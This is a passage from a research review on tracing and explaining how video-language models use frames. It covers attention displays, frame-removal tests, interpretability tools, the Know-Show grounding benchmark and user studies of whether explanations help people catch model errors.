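T-Star, which searches a video for relevant frames, shows how frame selection can affect a consistency test. When Xia and colleagues placed a short clip within a longer video, T-Star kept only 72.6% of the accuracy it had on the clip alone, the lowest share of any system listed, and its scores varied irregularly with the clip's position. They suspect that its first round of sampling often missed the clip, which a trace of the language model could not have revealed.

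To trace how a model handled a long video, a researcher needs a record of which frames the model received, at what resolution, and which tokens were merged or removed. If the relevant moment is missing from that record, the researcher can insert its frames and ask the question again. If the model now answers correctly, this suggests that the error came from how the frames were selected. If the answer is still wrong, this suggests a problem in how the model processed them.

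### Known pathways on longer videos

The pathways found in short clips have had only limited testing on long videos. On LongVideoBench, Kim and colleagues kept only the 42% of links that had been enough on short clips, and overall accuracy barely changed. It went from 40.9% to 39.4% on questions about which object came before or after another, from 44.4% to 43.2% on questions about tracking an object, and from 52.9% to 54.0% on the third type of question. The tracking questions come closest to testing whether an object keeps its identity, which the other studies in this section hardly examine.

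Although the videos were long, the full model had 25.7 million links in this test, the same as with the short clips, so it received only 8 frames per video, or one every 75 seconds for a ten-minute video. The result shows that the same pathways are enough for widely spaced frames and for questions about longer stories. It doesn't show what happens when attention is spread over thousands more video tokens.

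Kim and colleagues ran knockouts in VideoLLaMA3 on up to 24 frames, or 3,456 video tokens, and still found that the same layers were involved. Gou and colleagues used 32 frames per video on Video-MME, whose 900 videos last about 17 minutes on average, so the frames were about half a minute apart. The models again needed access to the video only in roughly the first 60% of their layers.

These checks therefore use at most 32 frames, compared with the 512 in the table above. At 512 frames, a model may still exchange information between frames in the same early and middle layers, or it may rely more on the question tokens to pick out separate moments. There is some reason to expect a change, because the shape of position bias shifted with length in several models even though the inserted clip stayed the same.

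## Can a person understand and check these traces?

To decide whether to believe a model's one-sentence answer about an hour of footage, a person needs to know which moments and areas of the picture the model used, whether they were enough for the answer, and what change to the video would have altered the answer. An attention map only suggests which moments and areas the model may have used. Checking the other two requires running the model again on changed input.

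### One question, one display

Suppose LLaVA-OneVision-7B receives 32 frames of the one-minute jacket clip and answers "wear jacket". The next two tables use invented numbers to sketch a display for this answer. The first table, which stands in for the timeline and the heat maps, shows each frame's attention divided by the share the frame would get if attention were spread evenly.

| Time | Frame | Attention relative to an even spread | Brightest area on the heat map |
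|---|---|---|---|
| 19 s | 11 | 4.0 | Hand holding the jacket |
| 21 s | 12 | 5.5 | Left sleeve |
| 23 s | 13 | 4.5 | Left sleeve and shoulder |
| 25 s | 14 | 3.0 | Collar |
| Rest of the clip | 28 others | 0.5 on average | Varies |

Four frames get 53% of the attention on the video, and the bright areas look sensible. From this alone, an observer would probably conclude that the model tracked the arm going into the sleeve. The second table shows a test of that conclusion.

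| What the model receives | Answer | Probability of "wear jacket" |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 frames | Wear jacket | 0.88 |
| Blank frames only | Wear jacket | 0.55 |
| All except frames 11–14 | Wear jacket | 0.80 |
| All except four neighbouring frames elsewhere (average) | Wear jacket | 0.87 |
| Only frames 11–14 | Wear jacket | 0.82 |
| All frames in reverse order | Take off jacket | 0.19 |

The video raises the probability by 0.33 over blank frames. The four bright frames provide 0.27 of that on their own, so they are nearly sufficient. But they aren't necessary. Removing them lowers the probability by only 0.08, because the frames before them show the jacket in the person's hand and the frames after them show the person wearing it. Reversing the clip changes the answer, which suggests that the order of the frames mattered.

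The fourth row controls for the effect of removing any frames at all. It removes neighbouring frames because removing four scattered ones would leave a near-copy of each in the video. The blank row also needs careful interpretation, since a model that must choose between two options will favour one even without evidence. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, five students answered questions about blank videos of 5 to 60 seconds and always chose the option "cannot determine". Giving the model the same option would test whether it can indicate that evidence is missing.

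A display for researchers could also show the model's answer after a knockout beside its original answer, as Kim and colleagues do. When they cut the links between frames, their model's answer changed from a person standing up to the person sitting on a chair. Readers grasp this faster than a drop in probability, although a few selected examples can't show how often the answer changes.

Even a well-tested heat map doesn't show which information the model used from the highlighted area. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football scene in which the map highlights a player and the ball. The model may have used the kick, the path of the ball or simply the presence of a ball. As an alternative, *TraCE* follows points through the training videos, groups similar paths into "trajectory concepts", and makes a model answer from these and from lists of objects and scenes.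 Accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 points in recognizing actions and rose by 0.4 points in answering questions. However, the method builds a separate model that is easier to explain, and doesn't trace how an existing video-language model reached its answer.

### What the existing tools display

Most interactive tools come from work on still images. *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lets a user pick an attention head and a word and see a heat map over the picture, or play an animation that moves through the sentence word by word. Other plots show how the vectors of words and image patches move closer together or further apart from layer to layer. The tool loads attention weights saved in advance, and the published demonstration has them for 100 examples.

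It can also rank heads by a chosen measure, such as how well a head's map for a person matches that person's outline. In the model that Aflalo and colleagues examined, this correlation averaged above 0.5 in the middle and later layers and below 0.1 in the early ones. The measure finds heads whose maps look plausible to a viewer, but it doesn't test whether the answer depends on those heads.

*LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) provides a chat window where a user can upload a picture, ask about it and edit it to see whether the answer changes. The tool shows raw attention and maps based on the gradient method of Chefer and colleagues. It also proposes a small set of image patches that would change a word of the answer if masked. It derives this set from attention in the last layer, starting in the published example with the 50 patches that receive the most, so the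 user should still mask the patches to check that the word changes.

Two examples show how rewording a question or editing a picture helps people check a trace. When asked about a picture of a garbage truck, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered that the door was open, but when the question was reworded, it answered that the door was closed. The maps gave the text more relevance than the picture. In another picture, the researchers changed the colour of a man's shirt, and the model's answer changed to match. In both cases, asking again after the change gives stronger evidence than the map does, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

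*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a code library with attention views, the logit lens and ways to disable parts of a network. The library covers more than 75 vision and video models, including the video encoders ViViT and V-JEPA. It can show what happens inside a video encoder, but not how a language model uses the encoder's output to answer a question.

Two of the studies of video-language models have public pages, which show selected results. Zhang and colleagues' page shows their logit-lens example of a person standing up and a few answers they corrected by amplifying temporal heads. Kim and colleagues' page shows their attention maps and knockout curves. It also links to their code, which a programmer could use to trace another clip.

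| Tool or page | What it covers | What a person can examine |
|---|---|---|
| VL-InterpreT | Models for pictures and text | Saved examples, by head and layer |
| LVLM-Interpret | Models for pictures and text | Their own picture, with edits |
| Prisma | Image and video encoders | The encoder's internals, through code |
| Zhang and colleagues' page | Video-language models | Selected examples |
| Kim and colleagues' page | Video-language models | Selected figures, or other clips through code |

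None of the five has an interface where a person can load a clip, question a video-language model, and see its attention next to the answers it gives after frames are removed. Pasting several frames into one picture for LVLM-Interpret would be a poor substitute, because the image encoder would mix the frames before the language model received them.

The closest interface for video is a web tool for artists, described in *Attention of a Kiss* (2025). It shows attention in a video generator rather than a video-language model, first as an average and then down to one head in one layer. In general, little research has looked at how to present explanations to people. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of input, highlights only three works on the subject, VL-InterpreT and two others for models that generate text.

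### Times and boxes the model writes itself

Asking the model to point to its evidence is simpler. It can write "at 21 seconds" or give the corners of a box, which anyone can compare with the video. This also works for closed models whose attention weights outsiders can't obtain.

In *Know-Show*, Sugandhika, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this. Their benchmark has 2,500 questions, 500 in each of five categories. In four categories, the model must draw a box around a person, an object or hands during a named action, and give the time. It gets credit if the time falls within the action and each box shares with a correct one at least a quarter of the area the two cover together. In the fifth category, it must say, for example, which of three actions starts first and when. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers, with a tolerance of two seconds in the last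 column.

| Model | Person | Object | Person and object | Hands and object | Action and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 10.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 0.3 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with attention selection | 9.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with written times | 18.2 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
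| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with both (GRAM) | 26.6 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 11.8 or 23.7 |
| People | 82.0 | 94.7 | 74.7 | 79.5 | 94.4 |

The human scores cover 250 of the questions and come from four volunteers with a background in computer vision. Telling models to think step by step made little difference. On the person questions, GPT-4o scored 10.6% with that instruction and 11.0% without it.

#### Feeding attention back into the model

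The last three Qwen rows test GRAM, Sugandhika and colleagues' attempt to tie each step of the model's reasoning to the video. Whenever the model starts a new step, GRAM averages the attention of the token that starts it over all heads and layers. It then adds the 64 video tokens with the most attention to the input again before the model continues. GRAM also writes the time next to each frame.

Attention selection alone helped only with people and made the answers about time worse. In one example, it enabled the model to draw a box around a refrigerator, but the model placed the start of its opening at 7.5 seconds, when the person was already taking food out. The two parts work far better together than their separate gains suggest, especially on questions about a person and an object. GRAM's score on those questions also depends on resolution, falling from 28.0% to 11.4% when the longer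 side of the picture shrinks from 512 to 336 pixels. The comparison is therefore fair only if every version received pictures of the same size.

The paper gives two values for GRAM's last score, 11.8% in the main results and 23.7% in the comparison of GRAM's parts. The 23.7% fits better with the 22.3% reported at the lower resolution. If 11.8% is right, GRAM made the model worse at this task.

The method doesn't guarantee that each reasoning step is grounded in the selected tokens, although Sugandhika and colleagues describe the steps as explicitly grounded in them. All the other video tokens remain available, and the model may ignore the repeated ones. Repeating 64 random tokens instead would show how much the choice of tokens matters.

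#### Why a correct time may not be the evidence

A model can give the right time for an event without having used that moment to choose its answer. In the jacket clip, it might choose "wear jacket" because the last frame shows the jacket on, and then find the moment of dressing only because the user asked for a time. Know-Show's format for the fifth category also puts the action before the time, so the time could have influenced the choice of action only if the model had worked it out beforehand, for instance in the scratch area that the prompt allows.

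Whether a model names the right action may be unrelated to whether it gives the right time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the right action in 56.0% of cases and gave an acceptable time in 28.1%. If the two were unrelated, both would be right in 15.7% of cases, which matches the published result. A correct time from this model therefore did not make a correct action more likely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives 53.9%, but the actual figure was 60.1%, so its times and actions were somewhat connected. VideoChat2, an older open model, named the right action in 98.5% of cases, more often than people did. But its times were off by 43.1 seconds on average, and most of the benchmark's videos last only about half a minute.

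To check a time the model states, an observer can remove the frames around it and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that moment, though it may still have used it. The observer can also write a wrong time into the model's reasoning and let it continue. If the answer doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on the written time. Du and colleagues also found cases where the written time was wrong even though a few attention heads focused on the right event.

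A log of what a system did is more reliable than the system's own account. *HPP* (2026) describes a language model that searches long videos by writing code, and a dashboard that replays each function call with the information it returned. The replay shows which segments the system requested, but not how the language model weighed the results.

### Do explanations help people spot errors?

No published study appears to test whether explanations help people predict a video-language model's errors. Lee and colleagues ran user studies on how interpretable people find their model's concepts, but that model scores answers from a given list instead of writing text, and people who find an explanation clear may still be unable to use it to catch a mistake.

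The closest study, *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020), used an older kind of system. A network labelled the frames of cooking videos, and a probabilistic model used the labels to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person cut an orange on a plate. The display marked the relevant segments under the video's progress bar and showed scores for the action, the object and the place.

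Participants recruited online answered 20 questions about videos. One group had only the video, a second also had the system's answers, and a third had the answers with genuine explanations. The fourth had the same answers with explanations taken from other questions. The system answered 16 of the 20 correctly. The three groups that saw its answers then had to predict its answers about new videos, without seeing any output.

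The mismatched explanations significantly lowered people's performance and their agreement with the system, compared with both genuine explanations and no explanations. People evidently noticed that something was wrong, but these explanations were easy to doubt because they pointed to irrelevant parts of the video. People would not have that reason to doubt an unfaithful heat map that highlighted something relevant, such as the sleeve.

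Studies with still images suggest this is a real danger. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people predicted whether a model would correctly answer a question about a picture. They were right 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% with them. They tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted relevant areas, but a model can attend to the right object and still misjudge it. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that people shown heat maps predicted an image classifier's errors less accurately than chance, with 46.9% accuracy for false positives and 36.7% for false negatives.

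Heat maps don't always increase trust. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a randomized trial in which people estimated ages from photographs with a model's help. Seeing the model's prediction made people more accurate, but adding a heat map did not significantly change their accuracy or trust, even when the map was random.

People judge a model's answers better when the explanation points to something they can check. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), a model marked where in a document it found its answer, and participants reliably told correct answers from wrong ones. A box around a printed date is easy to verify because a person can read the date and see whether it answers the question.

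Research on text supports the same conclusion. In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and some used them to recognize persuasive but misleading explanations. Without such checks, people easily accept a fluent answer. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants' final answers agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in 9 cases and disagreed in 4.

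For video, the segment itself serves as the evidence passage, and the observer should be able to play it with a few seconds on either side. A still frame with a highlighted sleeve can't show whether someone is putting a jacket on or taking it off.
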